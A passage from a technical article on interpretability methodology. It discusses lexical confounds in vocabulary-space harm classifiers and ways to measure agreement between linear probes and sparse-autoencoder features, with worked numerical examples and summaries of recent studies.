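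Some of these equivalences fail under other training recipes. Many pipelines first rescale each logit to unit variance. Shuffling the rows still has no effect, but rotating vocabulary space does, because it mixes the logits before the rescaling. With a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* also tried, shuffling likewise has no effect but rotation does.

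### Softmax and top-ranked tokens

Softmax is nonlinear, so a linear classifier on the probabilities is no longer a linear probe on h. Most probabilities are close to zero, so the few likely tokens dominate the classifier's input. Shuffling the rows of the output head still has no effect after refitting, because it only reorders the probabilities, but rotating vocabulary space changes the result.

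A classifier on log-probabilities is also a linear probe if its weights sum to zero, as they do in the evaluation-awareness detector.

Keeping only some tokens loses information. With 40 fixed tokens, the classifier can use only combinations of their 40 rows, which cover at most 40 of the thousands of dimensions. Shuffling the rows is then a real test, because the same 40 positions now hold the rows of 40 random tokens. But if the experimenter picks the 40 tokens by their logits and repeats that step after the shuffle, they will get the same 40 rows under new names.

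If the classifier gets the highest-ranking tokens for each prompt, the right control depends on how it uses them. A classifier that learns a weight for each token from labelled prompts can relearn those weights after the token names are shuffled. The detector of false answers described earlier did well with random codes for its tokens for much the same reason. A person or language model that already knows what the words mean can't relearn them this way, so shuffling the names tests whether the meanings matter.

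*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decoded hidden states of DeepSeek V3 at filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer. A judge model then tried to identify the answer from each list of the top 50 tokens. As a control, the study gave the judge another example's list from the same task, which cut its top-1 accuracy from 74.6% to 0.6% on 350 questions. The lists therefore differed between examples, and the judge wasn't guessing from the type of question. But the swap doesn't change the output head, so it can't separate the hidden state's contribution from the head's.

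### Word lists and matched decoys

Shuffling the labels is a valid control for a fixed word list. The list involves no refitting, so any reassignment of rows to words changes its score.

When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's output head to hidden states from an early Pythia-1B checkpoint, it chose correctly between words such as "is" and "are" 92.5% of the time. They then rotated that head in hidden-state space to match the early checkpoint's own head as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. The rotation aligned the two heads overall but lost the small part that mattered for the choice.

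The part of the output head that supplies the result can be very small. In one experiment, a sparse dictionary described the head's rows, as an SAE describes hidden states. Removing eight of the dictionary's features from the reconstructed head lowered accuracy on these choices from 90.0% to 48.7%. Removing eight random features of similar size and frequency of use left accuracy at 93.1%.

A shuffle is a crude comparison for a word list because most tokens in the vocabulary are fragments, foreign words and code. Almost any list of common English words will behave differently from those. Better decoys match the real list in everything except meaning:

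1. For each listed word, find tokens with a similar corpus frequency, number of characters and row length, and with the same capitalisation and leading space.
2. Draw one token from each of these groups to make a decoy list, and repeat this a thousand times.
3. Score every decoy list on the same prompts, with higher scores always counting as harmful.
4. Report how many decoys do at least as well as the real list.

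If refusal words reach an AUROC of 0.85 but a third of the decoys reach 0.80, the 0.85 is less impressive. The two classes of prompt probably differ in some broad way that affects the scores of many rows.

A logit is the length of the row times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them, so words with long rows dominate a sum of logits. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that output rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then get shorter for the most common tokens. A moderately rare word and a very common one can therefore have equally long rows, so matching words on row length alone isn't enough to control for frequency.

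### Correcting for background frequency

Common words can fill a list of top tokens for almost any text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, before rarer words that fit the context replace them. Wu, Cui and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they passed whole-text vectors from three models through the output head (*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, 2026).

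The simplest correction is to subtract each token's average logit over a large set of ordinary prompts. This changes which tokens rank highest, which helps a person reading the list. It does not help a refitted linear classifier, because the classifier's offset absorbs the change, and it leaves the AUROC of a summed word list unchanged, because every prompt's score moves by the same amount. It does change scores that divide by the length of the logit vector, such as HiddenDetect's cosine.

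Wu and colleagues correct the hidden state instead. They work backwards from word frequencies to the hidden state that would produce them, then remove one singular direction at a time and record how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens change. Removing directions with the largest or smallest singular values changes these logits by far the most. Their filter drops both groups of directions, which improved scores on MTEB, a set of text-embedding tasks, by up to 14.1%.

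For a probe, this filter is better used as a check than as a default. It deletes the small directions that matter a lot for next-token prediction, and some of that information could be relevant to harm. The two findings are compatible, since common words make up much of what a model has to predict. If a probe's score collapses under the filter, the probe may have relied on background frequency, or the filter may have removed information the probe needed. Running the filter on a probe fitted directly to the hidden state and comparing the drops in score would help distinguish these explanations.

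### What the head has learned

Real output heads contain both trivial and meaningful structure. Miyashita listed the tokens at the extreme of each leading singular direction. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top direction picks out punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". In Gemma-2-2B, it picks out spellings with the long s found in books printed before the nineteenth century. Several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's leading directions pick out Korean characters. Some other groups are closer to concepts, such as a group of adverbs of judgement in Gemma-2-2B ("obviously", "inevitably"). A classifier that relies on the leading directions could easily use language, spelling or punctuation, all of which tend to differ between datasets.

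Vocabulary matrices develop different kinds of structure at different speeds. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked them through training and found that the matrices' agreement with measures of meaning and grammar peaked about 15% of the way through. In the input embeddings, words of similar frequency kept moving closer together for the rest of training. Rare words kept some trace of their random starting positions, while the most frequent words lost it completely.

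Frequency and spelling could in principle explain the apparent word categories in a head. He and colleagues ruled this out for most of their 35 categories in Pythia-160M, using three controls:

- A classifier saw only each token's frequency, character length, row length, spacing and type. From step 512 of 143,000 onwards, the classifiers on the actual rows had a higher median accuracy.
- Random sets of tokens, matched on the same properties, replaced the members of each category.
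- The category labels stayed the same in number but moved at random among tokens with matching properties.

By step 1,000, accuracy for all 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both random controls. These thresholds are rough because each control had only 20 random draws per category, but at the end of training the typical accuracy was 0.27 above the threshold.

They also found that for 37% of the category members in the test set, a variant such as "Dog" for "dog" was in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. Accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants. Tests that hold out words from a vocabulary-space classifier should therefore hold out their variants too.

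In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) recover word categories using only the sign, plus or minus, of each number in a model's hidden state. They feed the model each vocabulary token on its own. For a category such as animals, they take 50 example tokens and keep the dimensions whose sign best separates these from the rest of the vocabulary. They then score each token by the share of those dimensions that have the expected sign.

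Across four models and 175 categories, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.995 and 1.000. In copies of the models with random weights, at most 11 of the 175 categories were detectable, so the structure comes from training. These averages seem to come from the same tokens that defined each detector. But in a separate test on Gemma 3-4B with unseen examples of 153 categories, the detectors averaged 0.990, compared with 0.971 for the best single SAE feature.

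The signs in the embedding matrix alone, without running the model, gave nearly the same AUROCs as the hidden states. This is strong evidence that vocabulary matrices store categories of words. It provides little evidence about categories of prompts, because a single token presented alone carries almost only lexical information.

In a second experiment, which is closer to working with prompts, Nalagatla and colleagues built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from the output head alone and used it to classify documents from Gemma 3-4B's hidden states. With one concept per class, its accuracy was 0.837, compared with 0.891 for an SAE trained on hidden states. With 50 concepts per class, the output-head dictionary reached 0.946 and the SAE 0.944. The four tasks were to identify a news topic, an encyclopaedia category, a language or a person's profession, all of which individual words reveal. The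 output-head dictionary would probably do worse on a task that depended on how the words combine.

### Splitting a token's score

When a word list works, the experimenter may want to know which of the head's regularities it uses. *Sparse Readout Prism* answers this by training an SAE on the rows of the head. Each row w_v becomes an average row μ, a sparse sum of shared feature directions dᵢ with coefficients c_vᵢ, and a remainder r_v. For any weighted sum of logits with weights a_v, the score then splits exactly:

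score = (Σ a_v) h·μ + Σᵢ (Σ a_v c_vᵢ) h·dᵢ + h·(Σ a_v r_v)

The sums without an index run over tokens. If the weights add up to zero, as in the difference between two logits, the average row cancels. This is another reason to subtract control words from a word list.

For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects. Across 8,009 such differences in six models, estimates from the features alone had a median error of 10.1%. Depending on the model, 71.6% to 81.2% of the estimates had the right sign and were off by no more than half the true difference. The remainder can be large, so any explanation based on the features should also report it.

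The features can also separate meanings that share a token. *Sparse Readout Prism* chose eight features for each sense of a word from labelled sentences, then used them to identify the sense in new sentences. Balanced accuracy was between 79.8% and 92.3% on three models, compared with about 41% after shuffling the training labels. A word list can't do this, because it scores "bug" the same way in both senses.

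Word lists also depend on how the experimenter fitted the readout. On Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different top tokens for the same hidden states on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on 1% to 10%. An English list could therefore miss a concept that a Chinese-fitted lens shows as a Chinese word. In about 60% of the cases where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens, so features vary less than top tokens with the fitting language.

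This method can give different answers for a classifier trained on all the logits, because infinitely many weight vectors a produce the same probe u and can divide its score among the features differently. Choosing the shortest a at least makes the division unique. The features also vary between training runs. On Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier dictionaries agreed on.

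### Confound or store of meaning

An output head that improves a probe's score can be seen as a confound, since its strongest directions reflect frequency, script and spelling, and a classifier that benefits from them may have detected a difference between datasets. It can also be seen as a store of word meaning that the model learned from its training text. Many rules can fit a few hundred prompts, so a classifier trained on them needs some bias toward certain rules, and a bias toward treating related words alike seems better than none.

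*Vocabulary-Defined Semantics* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) offers earlier support for the second view. It used the head's pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square) to give each token its own hidden-state vector, called a "semantic basis". Using these vectors as cluster centres improved text classification by an average of 3% to 49%, depending on the model. The word categories that remain under matched controls also support this view.

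The real head may beat the rotated ones because it steers the classifier towards a shortcut or because the information about words in the head helps with harder cases. Rotation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the experimenter can do so by measuring how the real head's advantage changes when the wording does. Suppose the real head scores 0.95 on ordinary prompts and the typical rotation scores 0.91. If the real head falls to 0.80 on pairs that share alarming words and the rotations fall only to 0.86, the head was steering the classifier towards a shortcut. If the real head instead scores 0.88 on those pairs and the rotations score 0.80, the information about words in the head was helping with the harder cases.

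Some results will fall between the two. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the hidden states for words such as "walk" into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and a part specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. In all six models, the part specific to the combination grew with depth and overlapped with the other two, so subtraction could not cleanly remove the word and leave its meaning in context.

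Both views are compatible with the claim that the hidden states separate the two classes, because the classifier is a linear probe on those states. If the head is a confound, it puts claims about words in doubt. The tokens with the largest weights become an even less reliable guide to what the classifier detects, since the shortest weight vector a gives token v the weight w_v · G⁻¹u, which favours tokens with long rows. Comparisons between models are also in doubt, because a higher score for one model's vocabulary-space classifier may reflect a more convenient head. Fitting ordinary probes to both models would avoid this problem.

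A word list's failure is also weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information. In the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final hidden state identified whether the subject was singular or plural in every sentence like "The author that admires the senators", while the output head scored the correct verb higher in only 75% of them. The states contained the subject's number, but the difference between the head's rows for the two verbs didn't point along the direction that encoded it.

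If the head stores meaning, a detector can legitimately use it, and the claims at risk are those about what the model worked out from the prompt. The head relates words to each other before the model reads anything, but whether a request to kill a process is harmless depends on the sentence. Nalagatla and colleagues offer some evidence that word-level knowledge can support such judgments. They built a harm detector from the sign patterns of a few words for weapons and violence. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming words, such as "kill a runaway process", with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of eight models within the first fifth of the layers. They conclude that the model detects intent at that depth. Testing a text classifier on the same prompts would show how much of this result requires the model.

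With a shared store of meaning, two methods that agree would also be less independent than they seem. An SAE is trained on states that were learned together with the model's vocabulary, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the tokens naming a class can predict which SAE features its members activate. A vocabulary-space classifier and an SAE feature could then agree because both depend on the same words.

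## Measuring agreement between a probe and SAE features

A harm probe and an SAE feature may have similar directions, their scores may rise on the same prompts, or a few features together may reproduce the probe's output. The same probe can score high on one of these measures of agreement and near zero on another, and each measure has its own chance level.

### Putting the probe and the SAE in the same space

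An SAE describes hidden states, so the researcher first has to turn a classifier on token scores into a hidden-state direction. Suppose the classifier gives token v's logit the weight a_v. With r(h) for the state's root mean square and Γ for the learned scaling in the final normalisation, the classifier's score is

a · W_U Norm(h) = (p · h) / r(h), where p = Γ W_Uᵀ a

p is the direction to compare with the SAE. For a list of refusal words, it is the sum of the words' rows in the output head, rescaled by Γ. Most SAEs read the state before normalisation, so omitting Γ would give the wrong vector. A classifier that uses probabilities or top-ranked tokens has no single direction, so the researcher can only compare its outputs with the features' activations.

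If the SAE comes from the layer that the classifier reads, the probe's score splits into parts:

p · h = p · b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ (p · dᵢ) + p · e

Here fᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and e is the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which can be large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in this way, using an SAE with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21. A probe could depend mostly on what such an SAE misses, so it is worth first checking that the probe still works on the reconstructed states.

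### What each measure compares

| Measure | What it compares | Level for unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The probe direction and what the feature adds to the state | 0.07 for the best of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions |
| Encoder cosine | The probe direction and the direction that switches the feature on | The same |
| Score correlation | The two outputs over a set of prompts | About 0.2 for the best of 65,536 features on 400 prompts |
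| Overlap of top features | Two rankings of the same dictionary | k²/m shared features in the top k of m |
| Reproduction | The probe's score and a weighted sum of a few features | Whatever equally active random features achieve |

A probe's cosine with a feature's encoder direction can differ a lot from its cosine with the decoder direction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain that hidden states cluster around a dominant average direction. An encoder direction close to this average would activate its feature on nearly every token, violating the SAE's sparsity constraint. Encoder directions therefore end up almost perpendicular to the average, while decoder directions are not constrained in this way.

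Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The two features have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. In the test text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their Jaccard index (cases where both are active divided by cases where at least one is) is therefore 7/366, or 0.019. A probe could likewise have a high decoder cosine with a feature that is inactive on almost every prompt the probe flags.

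The sign of the cosine also matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the best single feature for telling whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women. SAE coefficients are never negative, so the feature for the opposite class can be as informative as the one the researcher was looking for.

Correlating scores takes activity into account, but the labels can create a correlation on their own. Suppose the probe and the feature both have an average score of 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, with independent noise of variance 1 in each score. With equal numbers of each class, the scores correlate at 0.5 overall but at 0 within each class. The probe and the feature could be responding to different signs of harm. It is therefore better to report the correlation within each class, using the same token positions for both scores.

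To measure the overlap of top features, the researcher ranks the dictionary's features in two ways and counts those near the top of both lists. Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by |p · dᵢ| and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, about 20 times the 0.61 expected by chance, but 88 features in each list were missing from the other. The Jaccard index is 12/188, or 0.06.

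A related measure compares the sets of features active on two texts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses it to compare a model's average features under truthful and deceptive instructions. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether this overlap reflects meaning. For Gemma 3 270M, the overlap was essentially uncorrelated with human judgements of how typical an item is of its category, and it recovered category boundaries no better than ordinary hidden states. It followed the model's own similarities more closely. In SAEs that keep exactly k features active, each new feature that "yellow" adds to "shovel" must replace an existing one, so the overlap falls even though the phrase still refers to a shovel.

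The most direct way to find out which features account for a probe's output is to measure how well they reproduce it. Tiwari and colleagues gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that the weighted sum of the terms fᵢ (p · dᵢ) matched the probe's score, with a penalty on the total weight. Thirty features got weights above 0.5. Of the top 16, only 3 were among the 16 features with the largest |p · dᵢ|. The two rankings can differ because |p · dᵢ| doesn't reflect how often or how strongly a feature is active. A feature with p · dᵢ = 0.8 contributes nothing to most scores if it is active on one prompt in a thousand, while one with p · dᵢ = 0.3 and a typical coefficient of 10 usually adds about 3 points when it is active.

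Tiwari and colleagues fitted these weights to the full set of prompts. A fairer test would fit them on half of the prompts and report how much of the variance in the probe's score they explain on the other half. The researcher should also measure how much of the variance word counts explain. If word counts explain 80% and 30 SAE features explain 85%, the features add little to a lexical account of the probe.

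### Equally good probes can match different features

All of these measures assume there is one probe direction to explain. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic-regression probes with different penalties on the size of the weights. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed with the penalty. The unpenalised probe shared about 23 of its 30 features with the mildly penalised probe, about 18 with a more strongly penalised one and about 4 with the most strongly penalised one (Jaccard indices of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07). They therefore left these probes out of their main analysis and used a truth direction that doesn't require choosing a penalty.

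The choice of penalty especially affects feature matches for vocabulary-space classifiers, because the output head changes which directions the penalty favours. A classifier on logits and a probe on hidden states could have the same accuracy but match different SAE features. The researcher can repeat the comparison with several penalties that do equally well on validation prompts, and trust only the matches that appear under all of them.

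The choice of SAE matters too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B on features that each represent a single token. For 93% of the code and mathematics tokens, the number of layers that depended on the token's feature differed by at most two between the SAEs. For function words, this was true in only 29% of cases. If a probe matches a feature in only one SAE, the match may be due more to that SAE than to the probe.

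### Why 0.07 is too low a bar

In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of m such cosines is about √(2 ln m / d). For 65,536 features, this is 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.17 in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 in the larger model is about seven times the largest expected by chance. But the squared cosine is the share of the probe direction's squared length that lies along the feature, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves three quarters perpendicular to it. That perpendicular part could determine most of the classifications.

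The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, but hidden states vary more along some directions than others. SAE features are trained to reconstruct those states, and a probe trained with the usual L2 penalty is a weighted sum of its training states, so both tend to lie in the directions along which the states vary most. If 100 dimensions contained nearly all of this variation, the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.4. With 50 dimensions it would be about 0.55, so a cosine of 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

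Dictionaries also differ from each other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) picked the best features for words beginning with "a" and with two-letter combinations such as "ac". The median cosine between these features was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The researcher should therefore work out a baseline for the dictionary in use, which a few simple experiments can provide.

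Probes trained on shuffled labels give a much fairer baseline than random vectors, because they come from the same hidden states as the real probe and share its tendency to lie in a few directions. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe in exactly the same way, records its best match among the SAE features, and repeats this a few hundred times. However, a probe that has learned any real pattern in the prompts, including a difference in vocabulary, is likely to score above this baseline.

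**Probes for words.** To rule that out, the researcher trains probes to detect whether a prompt contains a particular word, using the same number of examples as for the harm probe. If probes for words such as "kill" typically have a cosine of 0.5 with their best-matching feature, word detection alone could explain the harm probe's 0.5. The researcher can also compare the harm probe's best-matching feature with the word probes. A feature that has a cosine of 0.5 with the harm probe and 0.7 with the probe for "kill" is probably a feature for the word.

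Replacement features should have firing rates and average coefficients similar to those of the chosen features on the prompts in question. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so random replacement mostly turns nonzero coefficients into zeros. Bondielli and colleagues replaced their part-of-speech features at random and saw performance drop sharply, as it probably would have for any set of active features. By contrast, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation per input in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, and over 30% in some.

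*Sparse Readout Prism* learns a dictionary of features from the rows of the output head. If a probe matches these features as well as it matches features learned from hidden states, the information in the output head is enough to explain the agreement.

Even a cosine near 0.1 can reflect a real connection. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) compared probe directions with rows of the output head in a model with 4,096 dimensions, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. A probe for how many items the model had to count aligned with those rows no better than chance in a permutation test. A probe for the token the model was about to produce reached only 0.115, even though the head reads out that same token.

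### One shared lexical direction

Harder baselines can show that a cosine is unusually high, but they can't identify its cause. Suppose a harm probe and an SAE feature are both vectors of length 1. Each has a component of 0.7 along a direction ℓ for violent vocabulary. The rest of the probe, with length 0.71, points along harmful intent, and the rest of the feature points along something perpendicular to both, such as the style of news reports. Their cosine is

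0.7 × 0.7 + 0.71 × 0.71 × 0 = 0.49

That is far above 0.07, yet vocabulary is all that the two share. To expose this, the researcher removes the component along ℓ from both vectors and measures the cosine of what remains, which here is 0. Other pairs with similar cosines behave differently:

| What the probe and feature contain | Cosine | Cosine after removing ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 along ℓ each, nothing else shared | 0.49 | 0 |
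| 0.7 along a shared meaning each, nothing along ℓ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 along ℓ and 0.5 along a shared meaning each | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Probe: 0.7 along ℓ, 0.71 along a meaning. Feature: that meaning only | 0.71 | 1 |

In the last row, the lexical component had been hiding a perfect match, so removal can raise the cosine as well as lower it.

Score correlations can make the first pair look much more alike. If hidden states have a variance of 9 along ℓ and 1 in every other direction, and the feature is treated as a linear score, the correlation is (0.49 × 9) / (0.49 × 9 + 0.51), or 0.90. The two would rank ordinary prompts very similarly, but their correlation would be 0 on prompts that all have the same value along ℓ. Matched-vocabulary pairs approximate this condition, so the researcher can correlate the change in the probe's score within each pair with the change in the feature's.

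Real vocabulary takes up more than one direction. One way to estimate and remove the lexical subspace is as follows:

1. List the words that best predict the label, along with their variants and close relatives.
2. For each word, average the hidden states of prompts that contain it and of prompts that don't, within the same class, and subtract. Comparing within a class keeps the difference between harmful and harmless prompts out of the result.
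3. Combine these differences into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Replace the probe direction p with p − QQᵀp, do the same for the feature directions, and recompute the cosines.
5. Repeat the shuffled-label baseline in the reduced space.
6. Remove equally many other directions along which the states vary just as much, and check that this lowers the cosine less.

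The second step could remove real agreement. Harmful prompts that contain "kill" are also more often about killing, so the subspace may include some of that meaning. Including many harmless uses, such as killing a process, should reduce this problem. A cosine that remains after the removal is therefore more informative than one that disappears, provided the subspace captured the words. To check that, the researcher can project Q out of the hidden states and train new word probes on them. If the new probes still identify the words easily, the subspace was too small.

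The reduced probe should also still classify prompts. If its AUROC on matched-vocabulary pairs is near 0.5, any remaining cosine similarity is between a feature and a part of the probe that doesn't help with classification.

### Decoder cosine as a proxy for meaning

Researchers often treat a high cosine between two features as a sign that they mean the same thing. Zhang and Wang tested this by embedding explanations of SAE features, which a language model had written from the texts that activate each feature most. The average similarity of the explanations rose steadily with decoder cosine. Across individual pairs, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.42, which is good enough to compare groups of features but leaves a lot of room for error about any one pair. *Position* (2025), which calls for separately trained SAEs to find the same features, sorted matched features from two SAEs into five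 groups by cosine and had GPT-4.1 rate how similar their explanations were. These ratings also rose with cosine.

Both results are weaker evidence about meaning than they seem, because the explanations come from each feature's top texts. Two features that respond to the word "bomb" will have similar top texts and explanations, and probably similar decoder directions. Separating the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning would require comparing pairs of features whose top texts share a topic but few words.

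Features with similar decoder directions also don't always have the same function. In 21.5% of the similar pairs that Zhang and Wang analysed, the two features were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, the positions where one feature was active fell largely within the other's.

A low cosine is also weak evidence that two features are unrelated. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for features that affect each other from one layer of Pythia-160M to the next. They tested combinations of an existing feature, a feature of the layer's update and a resulting feature. In 38,125 combinations, removing the update feature changed the resulting feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of those, neither of the first two features had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the resulting one.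 The figure was 53.6% in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B. High cosines were still informative. In Pythia, removal had a strong effect in 70.2% of the combinations where the update feature and the resulting feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. If a vocabulary-space classifier reads the last layer, its low cosine with a feature from an earlier layer is therefore little evidence that the two are unrelated.

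Feature splitting can hide agreement within a single layer. Suppose a probe direction is the sum of four perpendicular unit feature directions, divided by two to give it length 1. Each feature has a cosine of only 0.5 with the probe, but together the four reproduce it exactly. An SAE may well split "harmful request" this way, into features for weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared probe directions with features used for steering, which means adding directions to the hidden state to change what the model writes. They ranked features by how much their behaviour differed between positive and negative texts, then measured each feature's cosine with a linear probe. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the cosine fell roughly exponentially with rank, but some low-ranked features still aligned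 closely with the probe, which they attribute to splitting. For one ranking method, adding such neighbours to the chosen features raised the success rate of steering sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 46.9% to 47.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The match between the top features and the probe isn't independent evidence that either represents sentiment, because Liu and colleagues trained the probe on the same activations they used to rank the features. Any difference between the two sets of texts, including a difference in wording, would pull the probe and the top features in the same direction. A better test would be to choose the features on one dataset and train the probe on another with different vocabulary.

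### Class words and their instances

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Its main theorem covers properties that the model can pass on through a linear step such as the output head. It applies to a property that occurs in several contexts if some fixed weighted sum of logits, φ · W_U h, gives the same result whenever the property has the same value. Like any linear classifier on logits, this sum is a linear probe on the hidden state, with weights w = W_Uᵀφ. Two states with the same value therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The theorem shows that the relevant information lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

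The theorem's result depends mostly on the assumption that a linear readout exists. A lexical property such as "the prompt contains the word 'bomb'" can satisfy this assumption as well as a semantic one such as "the request is harmful", so the theorem is not evidence that a shared direction is semantic.

A small experiment gives some support to the idea that linear outputs matter. A two-layer transformer trained on modular division, with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual head, reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model still learned a more regular, circular representation, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs.

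The paper's second theorem makes a stronger claim, that the hidden state of a word such as "France" is proportional to the direction for the concept, so the word itself can serve as a probe. But exact proportionality doesn't follow from the paper's own decomposition, which allows a state to contain anything else perpendicular to that direction. The state for "France" presumably also encodes that the word is a capitalised noun. The measurements support a weaker claim. Across four datasets, the class word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86.0% to 97.6% of Llama-3-8B's attention heads.

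The researchers then trained SAEs on attention-head outputs, using only descriptions that leave out the class word, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each class of animal, they compared the 32 features most active on the class word with the 32 most often active on the descriptions. The two lists had 15 features in common for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

If every feature were equally likely to make the lists, a dictionary of 1,024 features would give one shared feature by chance. But some features are active on nearly any text about animals, or nearly any text, and these will appear on every list. A better baseline would compare the features for "bird" with those for descriptions of fish. If those lists also shared about 20 features, the 22 shared for birds would be weak evidence of anything specific to birds. Avoiding the class word removes the most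 obvious lexical cue, but a description of a bird is still likely to mention wings or feathers.

The same study compares classifiers built from class words with classifiers built from SAE features. On Llama-3-8B, the SAE classifiers were more accurate on four of eight tasks and the class-word classifiers on the other four. The SAE classifier scored 92.1% on animals, compared with 84.2% for class words, but only 38.3% on emotions, compared with 52.4%. Each figure comes from the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads, so all are probably somewhat inflated.

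### A vocabulary dictionary against a trained SAE

The closest published comparison between a vocabulary-space classifier and SAE features comes from Nalagatla and colleagues, whose sign-based dictionary, built from the output head, matched an SAE at classifying documents once it could use 50 concepts per class. They also tested the same dictionary, unchanged, at four layers of Gemma 3-4B against a separate SAE trained for each. The table gives the head dictionary's accuracy minus the SAE's:

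| Layer (of 34) | 1 feature per class | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.032 | −0.072 | −0.032 |
| 19 | −0.002 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| 25 | −0.054 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| 32 | −0.073 | −0.012 | +0.003 |

The head dictionary did worst at layer 5 when it could use many features, which makes sense because early states are least like the head's normal input. A much larger SAE, with 262,144 features, did no better than the head dictionary on the two tasks where both were tested.

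Preprocessing mattered almost as much as the choice of dictionary. The method subtracts an average state before taking signs. On two tasks, averaging over ordinary text instead of single tokens reduced the SAE's lead with one feature per class from 0.059 to 0.018. The two averages gave different signs for 48.5% of the dimensions.

Nalagatla and colleagues report the share of the SAE's above-chance accuracy that the head dictionary keeps, which ranged from 92% to 100% at layer 25. Measuring from chance inflates this share on tasks that individual words can solve. With ten features per class, the SAE scored 0.947 and the head dictionary 0.936, a share of 98%. If a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.90 on the same documents, the SAE would beat it by 0.047 and the head dictionary by 0.036, so the share measured from that baseline would be only 77%.

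Equal accuracy also doesn't imply that two classifiers agree. If each is right about 94.5% of the time, they could make the same mistakes or could disagree on 11% of the documents. To tell these cases apart, one would correlate their scores across the documents in each class, then repeat this on documents reworded to avoid the words that reveal the class.

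## What moderate agreement with SAE features shows

A harm probe could have a cosine of 0.5 with its best-matching SAE feature, well above the shuffled-label baseline, and still share only a direction for violent words with it. This is possible because both were trained on the same kind of hidden states. The meaning of a match therefore depends on what SAE features usually respond to.

### How many features follow tokens

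The most obviously lexical features respond to a single word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looks for features where one whole word and its variants fill at least 12 of the 20 strongest activations, and where the top activation is well above the second. In GPT-2-small, 364 of 294,912 features met both criteria, or about 0.1%. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the size of one layer's dictionary. Of the 364 features, 91% were in layer 0, where a hidden state contains little besides its own token. Looser thresholds that also admit word fragments raise the total to 7,171, or 2.4%.

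The decoder directions of single-token features had an average cosine of 0.67 with the input embedding of the word that activated them most, compared with 0.39 for other features. GPT-2-small uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output head, so a vocabulary-space classifier uses the same directions. Multiplying the decoder direction by the head ranked the word that most activated the feature first for 89% of single-token features, compared with 12% of the others.

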